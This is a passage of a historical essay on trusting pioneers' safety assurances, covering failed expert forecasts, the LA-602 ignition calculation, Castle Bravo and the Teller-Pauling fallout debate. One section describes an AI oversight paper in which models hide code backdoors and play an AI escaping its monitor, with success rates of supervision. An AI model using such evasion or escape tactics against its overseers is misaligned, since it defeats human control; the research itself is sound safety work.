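Several readers challenged Aird in the comments on his post. One argued that a correct but badly worded forecast does about as much damage as a wrong one. If experts have a reason to call a danger remote when they privately give it a 10% chance, the public cannot learn from them whether it is coming. The commenter added that Fermi must have lacked most of the information that mattered if he thought the chain reaction was probably impossible less than four years before he built the reactor. On this view, the exact percentage doesn't matter, because the case shows how hard such predictions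 are.

The same commenter mentioned that the AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The commenter wrote that things would look very different if everyone knew that such a remark meant a 10% chance. Another reader, ESRogs, was closer to Aird's view and said that learning about the 10% figure did change how the Fermi episode looked.

Aird replied that bad wording and bad judgement need different remedies. Rabi fixed Fermi's wording in a few seconds by asking for a number. Asking for a number doesn't correct bad judgement, and could make it worse by giving people a precise but wrong estimate to rely on. Aird's distinction is useful for judging Fermi as a forecaster. But the critics are right about members of the public who hear only the word "remote", since most people take it to mean much less than ten per cent. The phrase "not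 worried at all" has the same defect until somebody asks for a probability.

### Aird's other objections

The best-known example from outside physics is weaker than either of these. Wilbur Wright is said to have told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but the evidence is his own recollection in a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France. Aird thinks Wright may have made the story up because it flattered his achievement, unknowingly exaggerated it after seven years, or only been venting his frustration in 1901. Even if Wright meant it, he said it once and in private, so we can learn little from it about the forecasts experts make in public.

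Yudkowsky links to a list of quotations from eminent people who did not believe in flight, and Aird also checked the first and last of these. The first appeared to be genuine, but he found the last only on inspirational web pages that gave no source.

Aird points out that Rutherford's dismissal helped bring about its own refutation by provoking Szilard, which he thinks makes the error less surprising. A commenter replied that this makes matters worse, because experts whose denials cause the discoveries they deny would be dangerous guides. Aird partly agreed. But atomic energy would probably have arrived at about the same time if Rutherford had said nothing at Leicester. Hahn and Strassmann were investigating what they took to be elements heavier than uranium and owed nothing to Szilard's idea, and Fermi thought of the chain reaction independently.

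Aird's argument about secrecy has held up less well. Yudkowsky notes that most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the news of Hiroshima, and he expects powerful AI to arrive with as little warning. Aird answers that governments hid the bomb in wartime, whereas AI laboratories work in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on the history of technology at AI Impacts, replied that the argument depends on how open the laboratories will be when the decisive advances come, and that OpenAI was already becoming less open.

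One commenter questioned Aird's method, doubting that these cases were any less clear than the average twentieth-century expert prediction. Anyone who looks hard enough can find a reason not to count a failed forecast, such as that the expert was joking, was speaking privately, or meant a 10% chance. A critic who excuses failures on such grounds must examine the successes just as strictly.

There are clearer failures. Aird wonders whether Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all use the same doubtful examples because good ones are hard to find, though he had not searched. Badash and colleagues give at least two. In January 1936 Niels Bohr, whose theory of the atom had made him as much a pioneer as Rutherford, told the Royal Danish Academy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". The goal was practical atomic energy, and three years later he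 brought the news of fission to America. After a bishop proposed in 1927 that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years, Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate who led the California Institute of Technology, declared that "man is powerless to do any titanic physical damage". He relied on real data showing that only the heavy elements, which make up less than 1% of all matter, would release energy by breaking up. But he overlooked fusion, and how much 1% of the earth's minable crust would be.

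### Ten failures in a thousand

Aird's main objection is selection bias, which better examples would not remove. He guesses that the writers either looked for failed forecasts or picked them from a larger number they already knew. A commenter objected that even one or two cases can teach a great deal, just as someone who has no idea what a sweet weighs learns the right order of magnitude by weighing one from the packet. That is true of a sweet taken at random, but not of one that a friend picked out as the heaviest.

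Suppose that experts have made 1,000 dismissals in the history of technology. If 1% of them were wrong, a writer has ten failures to choose from, and if half were wrong, the writer has 500. An essay that quotes about four failures would look the same in either case.

The essay's four examples are very weak evidence of how often such dismissals fail. If history contains about 1,000 independent dismissals and each has a 1% chance of failing, the probability that at least four fail is about 99%. If each has a 50% chance, the probability is practically 100%. Finding four failures therefore favours the 50% rate over the 1% rate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01. The evidence would be much stronger if someone had drawn four dismissals at random and found that all four had failed. The probability of that is 1 in 16 if half of all dismissals fail, and 1 in 100 million if 1% do.

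The examples are some evidence against an extreme faith in experts. If only one dismissal in 1,000 failed on average, the probability of finding four failures would be about 2%. Aird similarly allows that the cases should shift the views of anyone who began by thinking that experts are almost certainly right. Many people may start with that assumption without noticing it, and Rutherford's example is a useful corrective for them.

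Kokotajlo argued that even hand-picked examples can be informative if the set they come from is small. If there have been only 100 important technologies, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are two of them, then at least 2% of important technologies have surprised nearly the whole world. This improves on just citing the famous failures, because it treats them as a fraction of a total. But it measures how often important inventions surprise people, not how often dismissals fail. It also leaves out every invention that people feared or hoped for but that never came.

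### How often pioneers dismiss a danger that is real

Even an accurate failure rate would not tell a listener how far to trust a dismissal. That depends on the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a listener thinks a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that pioneers dismiss the danger in 90% of the cases where it is unreal and 60% of the cases where it is real. Out of 1,000 such technologies, pioneers would dismiss the danger in 60 of the 100 dangerous ones and 810 of the 900 safe ones. After hearing a dismissal, the listener should put the chance of danger at 60 out of 870, or about 7%. If pioneers instead dismiss only 10% of the real dangers, the figure is 10 out of 820, or about 1%.

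The same dismissal from the same kind of expert can therefore lower the estimated risk slightly or by more than half, depending only on how often pioneers dismiss dangers that are real. A handful of quotations cannot show whether that rate is 60% or 10%.

The calculation also shows a weakness in the usual defence of experts, that they are nearly always right. Suppose there are 1,000 feared dangers, of which ten are real, and a group of pioneers dismisses every one. They are right 99% of the time, but their dismissals provide no evidence of safety, because the chance that a given danger is real is 1% both before and after they dismiss it. If they had instead sounded the alarm about nine of the ten real dangers and dismissed the other 991, a dismissal would lower the chance to 1 in 991. A critic who lists failures and a defender who cites a high success rate can therefore both be correct without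 establishing whether a dismissal makes danger less likely.

For atomic energy, Badash and colleagues nearly supply the missing figure. They collect both hopeful and dismissive statements by scientists over four decades, so their survey does not select for error. From the start of 1933 until just before the discovery of fission, eight of the scientists they name publicly dismissed practical atomic energy: Rutherford, Rabi, the chemists Victor La Mer and Samuel Lind, Einstein, the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington, Bohr, and H. C. Dickinson of the US National Bureau of Standards. Another six were hopeful or kept an open mind: Sheldon, Ernest Lawrence, Karl Compton, who was president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Arno Brasch of the University of Berlin, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, and Joliot. Lawrence said that hitting nuclei was "purely a matter of marksmanship". Landau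 remarked in 1934 that everything would be solved if somebody found a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons. Joliot predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions when he accepted his Nobel Prize in 1935.

Eight out of fourteen is 57%, close to the less reassuring of the two assumptions. The figure deserves little weight, because three of the eight were agreeing with Rutherford in one newspaper story and the statements are about whether atomic energy was usable, not whether it was dangerous. It is still a better guide than Rutherford's remark alone, and it shows that the experts were not unanimous, since a newspaper reader in 1935 could have found Nobel laureates on both sides.

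Atomic energy did arrive, so everyone who ruled it out was bound to be wrong. To learn whether these scientists' dismissals meant anything, we would also need to know how readily they dismissed ideas that really were hopeless, which the survey cannot show. Brasch may have had one such idea. He placed his hopes in experiments on a Swiss mountain, where he and a colleague used lightning to accelerate particles.

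### What a proper count would require

Settling the dispute would take a full set of expert dismissals, collected without regard to how they turned out and scored by fixed rules. A researcher might, for example, take every forecast in a century of presidential addresses to the British Association. The set would have to include technologies that never came and dangers that proved imaginary, as well as warnings, because a dismissal is informative only if the same people sometimes say the opposite.

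Scoring the predictions would be laborious. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected scientists to release atomic energy eventually, but only after people had travelled to the moon. He was right that they would release it, but they did so more than twenty years before the moon landing. Rutherford's remark counts as a success or a failure depending on which newspaper's report the scorer uses. The scorer would have to set rules for such cases before starting, or he could excuse any failure he liked.

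Nobody in the exchange over Aird's post could point to a study of this kind. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser, whose review of long-range forecasting Aird recommends, complains that most of the arguments he has seen are "purely anecdotal". Believers in such forecasting list predictions that look prescient, and skeptics list embarrassing ones. Aird takes the review as a sign that at least some versions of a proper count would be hard to do.

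Two other projects provide part of what is needed. Stuart Armstrong organised an assessment of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. This avoids selecting for hits or misses, but it covers only one man, who is famous for predicting too much, so it offers little evidence about people who predict too little. AI Impacts collected technological advances that broke sharply with earlier trends. It chose them by the size of the jump, not by how foolish the experts looked, and Kokotajlo proposed checking how many had surprised people at the time. This would be a less biased sample than the one Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell share, although it also leaves out technologies that never arrived.

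Such a count would mostly cover claims that something could not be done, because scientists have made many of them. Claims that something is safe would need a separate count, and one of its first entries would be the calculation that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere.

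## Whether the physicists were right that the atmosphere would not ignite

The physicists who built the atomic bomb concluded that it would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. This is the strongest case from nuclear history for trusting a technology's pioneers, because the feared harm was human extinction and nobody had any experience of it.

### From Berkeley to New Mexico

In the summer of 1942 about eight theorists met in Berkeley, California, to plan the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, led the group. Teller was already thinking about a larger weapon, in which a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until it fused. He asked whether the same heat might start fusion in the air, which is mostly nitrogen.

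Oppenheimer took a train to consult his superior, the Nobel laureate Arthur Compton, who was on holiday by a lake in Michigan. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, date the trip to that summer. In an essay for Nautilus, Ball dates it to July 1943, but this doesn't fit the recollections of Hans Bethe, who was in the Berkeley group. Compton wrote in his memoirs that he and Oppenheimer agreed more experiments were needed.

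Bethe had worked out the fusion reactions that power the sun, so few people were better qualified to judge. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and quickly convincing Teller and Oppenheimer. He had told another interviewer in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". So he first dismissed the idea on intuition, but he then checked it. At Los Alamos, where Bethe led the theoretical division, Teller had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail.

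The first test, code-named Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945. Fermi offered his colleagues bets on whether the air would catch fire, which Bethe understood as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators, had expected a quick flash. When the light lasted several seconds, he thought for an instant that the atmosphere had ignited. Bethe told Horgan that this never occurred to him. He was worried about the initiator, a part he had helped design, and thought the bomb might not explode properly.

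The best-known version of the calculation is LA-602, a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, after the Trinity test. Konopinski and Teller apparently produced an earlier report in 1943, but it was never published, so the evidence for what the physicists had established before the test comes partly from Bethe's memory. In October 1945, Teller conceded to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He had a reason to exaggerate the contrast, since he was arguing that his hydrogen bomb could not ignite the air.

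### How the calculation works

Fusion can spread through air only if it heats the air faster than the air loses heat. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates at each temperature and called their ratio the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

If the factor is above one, the air cools and the reaction dies out, whereas a factor below one would let the reaction sustain itself.

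The heat would come from collisions between nitrogen nuclei. Of the likely outcomes, the one that releases the most energy, 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle. Electrons would cause most of the heat loss. At these temperatures atoms break apart into nuclei and free electrons, and the hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons when they collide. An electron gives off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects it. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away.

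Below about a billion degrees, fusion is very rare because nuclei repel one another, and far more energy is lost than produced. The safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, falls as the temperature rises, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at a nuclear temperature of 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. A nuclear explosion heats the surrounding air to only a few million degrees, where the safety factor is much higher.

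The margin was also larger than it looked, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had a policy of exaggerating the danger when they were unsure. Physicists express the chance of a nuclear reaction as a cross section, which is the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody in 1945 had measured the cross section for fusion between nitrogen nuclei, so the three used the full geometric area of the nuclei, as if every direct hit caused fusion. They also assumed that every fusion released the whole 17.7 MeV, and they ignored some of the ways in which hot air cools.

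Overestimating the cross section made the argument stronger, because if the losses exceed an exaggerated rate of production, they must exceed the true rate by more. If the real cross section were a quarter of the assumed one, production would also fall to a quarter, and the safety factor would rise from 1.6 to 6.4. The physicists therefore needed to know only that the cross section could not be much larger than the nucleus itself.

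A second argument was that a bomb would have to heat too much air. An alpha particle from the fusion of nitrogen travels about 57 metres through air before losing its energy. In a much smaller fireball, the particles would escape into cold air and the reaction would stop. Heating just the nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the energy from completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of uranium. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought at most 1% of a bomb's energy could go into such heating, which raises the requirement to more than a hundred thousand tonnes. Only about one kilogram of plutonium fissioned in the Trinity bomb.

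Wiescher and Langanke point out that the Trinity fireball was opaque, so at first the radiation could not escape. But even trapped radiation takes up energy, and at very high temperatures it takes up an enormous amount. If all the nitrogen in a volume of ordinary air fused, and all the energy stayed there as radiation, the temperature would be only about 16 million degrees, thousands of times too low for ignition. In a large fireball the rays would also collide with hot electrons and take still more energy from them, an effect named after Compton, who discovered how light scatters off electrons.

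Overestimating a reaction guards against errors in its size, but not against leaving out another reaction. LA-602 therefore also considers other reactions, including collisions of nitrogen with protons, neutrons and alpha particles, and finds their contributions too small to matter. The report still ends less confidently than it begins. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They added that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere disastrously, and they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

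Yudkowsky admired this candour. According to *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, a summary of his 2008 post, he considered the report a genuine discussion of risk, unlike a later review of the dangers of a particle collider, which he regarded as public relations. A commenter suggested that Teller and his colleagues could mention a remaining risk because the military would pay for their work regardless.

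### What later experiments found

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure the missing cross sections for nitrogen and oxygen. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, later said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly what they were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion turned out to be less likely than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed.

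These accelerator measurements are better evidence than the planet's survival, because the experiments could have given an alarming result without hurting anyone. Anyone alive to ask would see that the planet had survived, however large the risk had been.

But the measurements came years after Trinity, and in the meantime the weapons changed. In 1946 the US Navy was preparing to explode a bomb under water, which is much denser than air and contains much more hydrogen. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied high pressures, wrote to Bethe that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what happens in conditions far beyond past experience. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and he most feared a public backlash against science if people learned that the argument for safety had been flimsy.

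Wiescher and Langanke think the fear of ignition persisted throughout the testing programme, whereas Bethe thought Konopinski's work had ended it. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever, equivalent to about 50 million tons of TNT, and the air did not ignite. Wiescher said in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* that the limits had luckily never been tested, but that in general the atmosphere is not dense enough to ignite.

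A firmer answer came in 1979, when Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, studied what it would take to make a planet's air or oceans explode. They concluded that nothing could do it on earth. An ocean would need about twenty times as much deuterium as the real ones contain, and even then igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times as powerful as the 50-megaton Soviet bomb.

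### Three in a million, or impossible

The public learned of the fear mainly from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. In a passage reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck reported that Compton said he would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly less.

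Later writers often get this number wrong. Horgan gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of the correct figure, and the proposal for a "Compton constant" discussed below gives three in 100,000, which is ten times too high. Sources also disagree about when the government declassified LA-602. Nautilus gives 1973, and Wiescher and Langanke give 1979. The released copy is stamped "verified unclassified", so officials may have reviewed it twice and both years may be right.

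In 1975 Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist at the University of Illinois, repeated Buck's figure in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and warned that a bomb might still ignite the air or the sea. Bethe replied the next year that there had never been such a probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton.

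There are other reasons to doubt her account. Ball notices that many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoirs almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview really took place. But AI Impacts points out that Compton lived for three more years after the article appeared and never disputed it. He may have named a limit, but it is much harder to believe that anyone calculated a figure just below it, because LA-602 contains no probability. A safety factor of 1.6 means that losses are 60% greater than production, and converting that into chances in a million would also require an estimate of how likely the calculation is to be wrong.

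Bethe and Compton were also answering different questions. The laws of physics determine whether nitrogen can burn in the open air, and it cannot, so no chance is involved. But in 1945 the physicists had to rely on their knowledge of those laws, and that knowledge could have been mistaken. The limit of three in a million applies to that uncertainty. AI Impacts calculates that a risk of this size to the 2.3 billion people then alive amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. No one in 1945 could have shown that the chance of a serious mistake was that small. By 1976, when Bethe wrote his letter, physicists had the Oak Ridge measurements and could reasonably be more certain than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had been.

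### A calculation that went wrong

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons. The bomb produced 15, the largest American explosion ever, and spread fallout over inhabited islands.

The bomb's designers had overlooked a reaction. Its fuel was a compound of deuterium and lithium. About 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron strikes it. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers assumed that the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. But a very fast neutron can break up lithium-7, producing tritium and another free neutron. The bomb therefore had much more fuel than its designers thought, and the extra neutrons also caused more fission in its uranium casing.

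In *The Precipice*, Ord compares the ignition calculation with the one for Castle Bravo. American weapons physicists got the first of these two major fusion calculations right and the second wrong. Ord warns against concluding that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was therefore as high as 50%, but he argues that such a record is not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on.

Ord's comparison is fair about the kind of mistake, since a missing reaction could have invalidated LA-602. Wiescher and Langanke find one that it left out. Neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. This reaction could not ignite anything, but its omission shows that a careful list of reactions can be incomplete.

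The two calculations had different purposes, however. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted an accurate yield, so any missing source of energy would make them wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only needed to show that one rate was larger than another, and they had deliberately exaggerated the smaller one, so their conclusion could still be right despite a mistake that would make a best estimate wrong. Similarly, if the designers had claimed only that the bomb would stay below 100 megatons, they would have been right despite the lithium-7.

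Two calculations are also a very small sample, and the result depends on which two someone picks. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 he and his colleagues thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but they later found it very difficult. Adding this second failure would make the record one right and two wrong. In this case, though, the physicists had overestimated how readily a fuel would burn, and the same error about the atmosphere would have led them to overestimate the danger.

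### Whether the physicists gambled

People who warn about AI often cite the Trinity test as an example of recklessness. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about slowing the automation of AI development. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment added to the letter that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere and had tested the bomb anyway. He feared that competition with China would push today's developers to take similarly excessive risks.

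A critic replied at length that the feared reaction involved nitrogen, not oxygen, and that the physicists had looked into the danger. Teller raised the concern, his colleagues investigated it, and they went ahead only after concluding that the bomb could not ignite the air. The critic thinks the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* was right to show Teller's theory failing on the blackboard, but regards the exchange in which Oppenheimer tells the general in charge that the chances are "near zero" as a dramatisation at best.

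The critic is right about the main point, though the reply makes the matter sound more settled than it was. Nobody measured fusion between nitrogen nuclei until years after Trinity. In Ball's account, Compton and Oppenheimer also decided to keep working on the bomb while they investigated the danger, because they feared that Germany would build one first. That gives Zhao's worry about competition some basis. But if Buck quoted Compton correctly, Compton said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. By that standard, a rival's progress would not justify a real risk of extinction.

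People who trust the pioneers can find more support in the episode than the critic did. The experts recognised an unprecedented danger without help from the public, and one of them corrected another within a short time. Resolving the alarm took a train journey and some weeks of calculation. Anyone who cites Rutherford and Fermi as evidence that pioneers are blind should also count Bethe, whose first instinct, to dismiss the danger, was sound.

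The other side can point out that Bethe had a theory of nuclear reactions that had already explained why the sun shines. He could use it to work out which particles could react and to set an upper limit on how often they would. Without the theory, his disbelief would have been little better evidence than Conant's moment of terror. The case therefore supports trusting experts who have made such a calculation, but it gives much less reason to trust an AI pioneer who says only that he isn't worried.

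### The "Compton constant"

Tegmark, who argued against LeCun in the 2023 debate, wants AI companies to calculate the risk from superintelligence, as he believes Compton did for the bomb. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, defines the Compton constant as the probability that a powerful AI will escape human control. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He hopes that if several companies calculated the constant and agreed on it, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

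The paper studies one way of keeping control, in which a trusted, weaker AI supervises an untrusted, stronger one. The researchers had language models play four games against each other. In Mafia, one model hides its identity from five others, who try to vote it out. In Debate, a judge has to pick the correct side. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the monitor, and a third decides what happens.

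Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the supervisor has a rating G and its opponent a rating H, the supervisor's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

When the opponent is 400 points ahead, the supervisor should win one game in eleven. But a model can be better at supervising than at escaping, so the researchers estimated how skill in each role rises with general ability. They then calculated what would happen if people bridged a large gap in several steps, with each trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one that would then become the next supervisor. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

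With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the best arrangement succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge guessing at random in Debate would be right half the time, so that result is less encouraging than it looks.

The paper also shows why a single probability is not enough. If such a test of control recurs at regular intervals of length τ, and each has a probability p of permanent failure, the time after which the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

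τ × ln(1/2) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With one test a year and a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure would reach 50% after about six and a half years. At three in a million, the limit Buck attributed to Compton, it would take about 231,000 years.

The Guardian reports that Tegmark calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. This is close to the failure rates in three of the four games, but the paper doesn't justify using those rates to estimate the real-world risk. Engels and colleagues say that the games are simplified, that a model that plans an escape in a game may be unable to carry it out, and that the steps of supervision may not be independent. They present the method as a first step, and would treat its output as an estimate of the constant only after testing it in more realistic settings.

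Nobody has made a calculation about superintelligence comparable to LA-602. In 2023 AI Impacts found no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction from AI, and noted that the theory of intelligence lacks the strong foundations of nuclear physics. The 2025 paper proposes a method, but it still lacks such foundations, because its curves are fitted to the behaviour of existing models and no known law guarantees that they will continue for much stronger ones.

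The games also differ from LA-602 because they exaggerate the danger in one respect and understate it in another. The researchers instruct the stronger model to be hostile, which exaggerates the danger as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated fusion, but the backdoors are simpler than real attacks and often obvious to a human reader. A high failure rate therefore does not show that superintelligence would escape, and a low one would not have shown that it was safe. To reassure people as LA-602 could, a company would have to overstate everything that might help an AI cause a catastrophe and show that the catastrophe still could not happen.

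## Whether Edward Teller was right about radioactive fallout

Teller helped show in 1946 that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the air. In 1958 he told the public that fallout from bomb tests was a trivial danger. Unlike the first assurance, the second depended on how small amounts of radiation affect living bodies, which physicists could not work out from the laws of physics.

The hydrogen bomb had made fallout a worldwide problem. According to Caron's *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout* (2003), the largest explosions threw radioactive material into the stratosphere, and it came down all over the globe, sometimes for years. Some of it was strontium-90, which behaves like calcium and collects in bones. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists. Teller and Albert Latter, another weapons physicist, answered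 it in Life magazine on 10 February and in a book the same year.

### The watch and the ounce

Teller and Latter (1958), in *Our Nuclear Future*, measured the danger in roentgens, an old unit of radiation exposure. Four or five hundred roentgens at once kills about half the people exposed. Fallout was giving people's bones about 0.003 roentgens a year, compared with 0.15 from cosmic rays, rocks and other natural sources. Moving from sea level to Denver would add about five times as much radiation as the fallout, and moving from a wooden house to a brick one might add ten times as much. A wristwatch with a luminous dial was also a stronger source than fallout, ten times as strong in the version of the claim in Krepon's *The Bomb and the Common Cold* (2010).

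Their most famous comparison was that worldwide fallout was as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. They took it from a table of reduced life expectancy, in which being 10% overweight shortens life by a year and a half and a lifetime of fallout at the level of the time shortens it by one to two days. For someone who should weigh 150 pounds, 10% is 240 ounces, so each ounce shortens life by a little over two days. The comparison is roughly correct if the table is accurate.

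Teller and Latter also suggested that small doses of radiation might do good. They mentioned experiments in which slightly irradiated mice seemed to live longer, and figures for 1947 in which Denver had 6.4 cases of leukaemia per 100,000 people, New Orleans 6.9 and San Francisco 10.3. These figures are very weak evidence, because San Francisco's rate was about 50% higher than New Orleans's even though both cities lie near sea level, so something other than altitude had a large effect. Teller and Latter conceded that the cities differed in many ways, and in the end claimed only that any harm from living in Denver was too small to notice.

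In the same chapter, they gave a less reassuring estimate. If harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose, each megaton of fission energy might give about 200 people leukaemia or bone cancer, though they added that the true figure could be zero, or a thousand or more. Tests up to then had released about fifty megatons, so the estimate implied perhaps 10,000 cases.

Officials went further than Teller. Willard Libby, a chemist and member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the American weapons, claimed that fallout could increase 15,000 times without hazard, according to Krepon's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*. Given Teller and Latter's figure for existing fallout, a person would then receive 45 roentgens a year, or more than 3,000 in a lifetime. Teller and Latter thought a person could receive 1,000 over a lifetime with no apparent effect, so Libby's claim was reckless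 even by their standard, unless he assumed a much lower starting level of fallout. In 1954 the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, said that radiation from the tests was far below levels "which could be harmful in any way".

### The debate of 20 February 1958

Ten days after the Life article, Pauling and Teller debated on KQED, a public television station in San Francisco. Melinda Gormley and the science writer Melissae Fellet describe the debate in *The Pauling-Teller Debate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Pauling read out Teller's statement that the people should be "honestly and completely informed" and said the article had not informed them that way. He estimated that continued testing at the current rate would cause disease-producing mutations in 15,000 children a year. He also said fallout was seriously affecting the health of people already alive.

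Teller replied that nobody had proved the alleged cancers and leukaemia "by any kind of decent and clear statistics". He said that there might or might not be damage, and that very small amounts of radioactivity might be helpful. He added that even men's clothing could cause mutations in sperm.

Teller was right that no statistics proved fallout harmful, but there would have been none whether it was harmless or had caused 10,000 cancers. Even without fallout, about six million people would die of leukaemia and bone cancer over the next thirty years. Chance alone would typically shift that total by only about 2,500, but nobody could predict it to within 0.2%, or 12,000 deaths, so 10,000 extra deaths would go unnoticed. The lack of proof therefore did almost nothing to distinguish the two possibilities. Pauling could not identify a single victim either, and had to infer the harm from the effects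 of larger doses.

Teller spent more of his time on the Soviet Union. He said its leader wanted "to bury us", and that disarmament had allowed Hitler to occupy Hungary, where Teller was born. He said war should be avoided except "when the freedom of human beings is at stake". He argued that continued testing kept America strong enough to deter an attack, so stopping was the greater danger. In the book, he and Latter argued that the Soviet Union could hide tests from inspectors, and that tests were needed to develop "clean" weapons, which would produce much less fallout. They wrote that without such weapons, a nuclear war would needlessly kill many noncombatants.

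Pauling answered that the existing stockpiles already deterred war and that he did not expect one. But he feared that if testing went on, many more countries would acquire the bomb and a catastrophic war would become likely. For the near future, then, Pauling was more alarmed about fallout and Teller about the Soviet Union, so calling Pauling a warner and Teller a dismisser describes only half of what each man said.

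### How both men could cite true numbers

If fallout gave every person a 1 in 100,000 lifetime risk of dying from it, no sensible person would change his habits to avoid it. Among the roughly three billion people alive at the time, that risk would mean 30,000 deaths. Whether the harm looks negligible or monstrous therefore depends on whether a speaker gives the risk to each person or the total number of deaths.

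Teller and Latter's own figures also combine a small risk to each person with a large total harm. Their 10,000 cases came to about 1 in 300,000 of the people then alive. A loss of one or two days per person adds up to between 440,000 and 880,000 years of life for the 160 million Americans of the 1950s. Neuman (1958), reviewing the book for the New Republic in *To Test or Not to Test*, calculated from its figures that testing might cause some two thousand cancers a year. He wrote that this seemed a great moral wrong, but that Teller and Latter were right.

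They treated mutations similarly, estimating that fallout was raising the number by 0.1%, which did not seem "a serious reason for worry". Teller made the case again in the Saturday Evening Post in 1962, and Pauling wrote a critique, *Comments on the article "The Fallout Scare"*, to send to Hans Bethe. Pauling wrote that about four million babies a year were born with gross defects, and that mutated genes were usually held to cause half of these cases. A 0.1% increase in those two million would mean 2,000 more babies born with gross defects each year, once the mutations had built up over many generations.

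Pauling accepted Teller's figure for the dose but objected to the words "dangerous" and "insignificant", which gave Teller's opinion instead of an estimate of how many children would suffer. He also saw that the comparisons to Denver and brick houses were flawed because natural radiation does harm too. By the geneticists' average estimate, it caused about 200,000 of the four million defective births each year. If fallout is a small fraction of natural radiation, its harm is therefore a small fraction of a large number.

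Pauling's figures also need checking. In the 1962 critique he estimated that testing ten megatons of fission a year would eventually raise the number of children with congenital defects by half a percent. He gave the increase as 100,000, but half a percent of four million is 20,000. In the debate he had given the figure of 15,000 children for a year of testing, but by November 1958 he was saying that ordering one large test meant sacrificing 15,000 unborn children, according to Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009).

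Pauling could multiply Teller's risks into large totals, but journalists could divide those totals into small rates. Time's *The Atom* reported his estimate that a single 50-megaton bomb would cause 40,000 defective or stillborn babies in the next few generations and another 400,000 over 6,000 years. The magazine pointed out that the 400,000 came to slightly more than one a week.

### What later studies found

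In 1983 Congress ordered a study of iodine-131, a fission product that neither man had emphasised in the debate. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it does its harm quickly. It settles on pasture, passes into the milk of cows that graze there, and collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink the milk. Children receive far larger doses than adults because their thyroids are smaller and they drink more milk.

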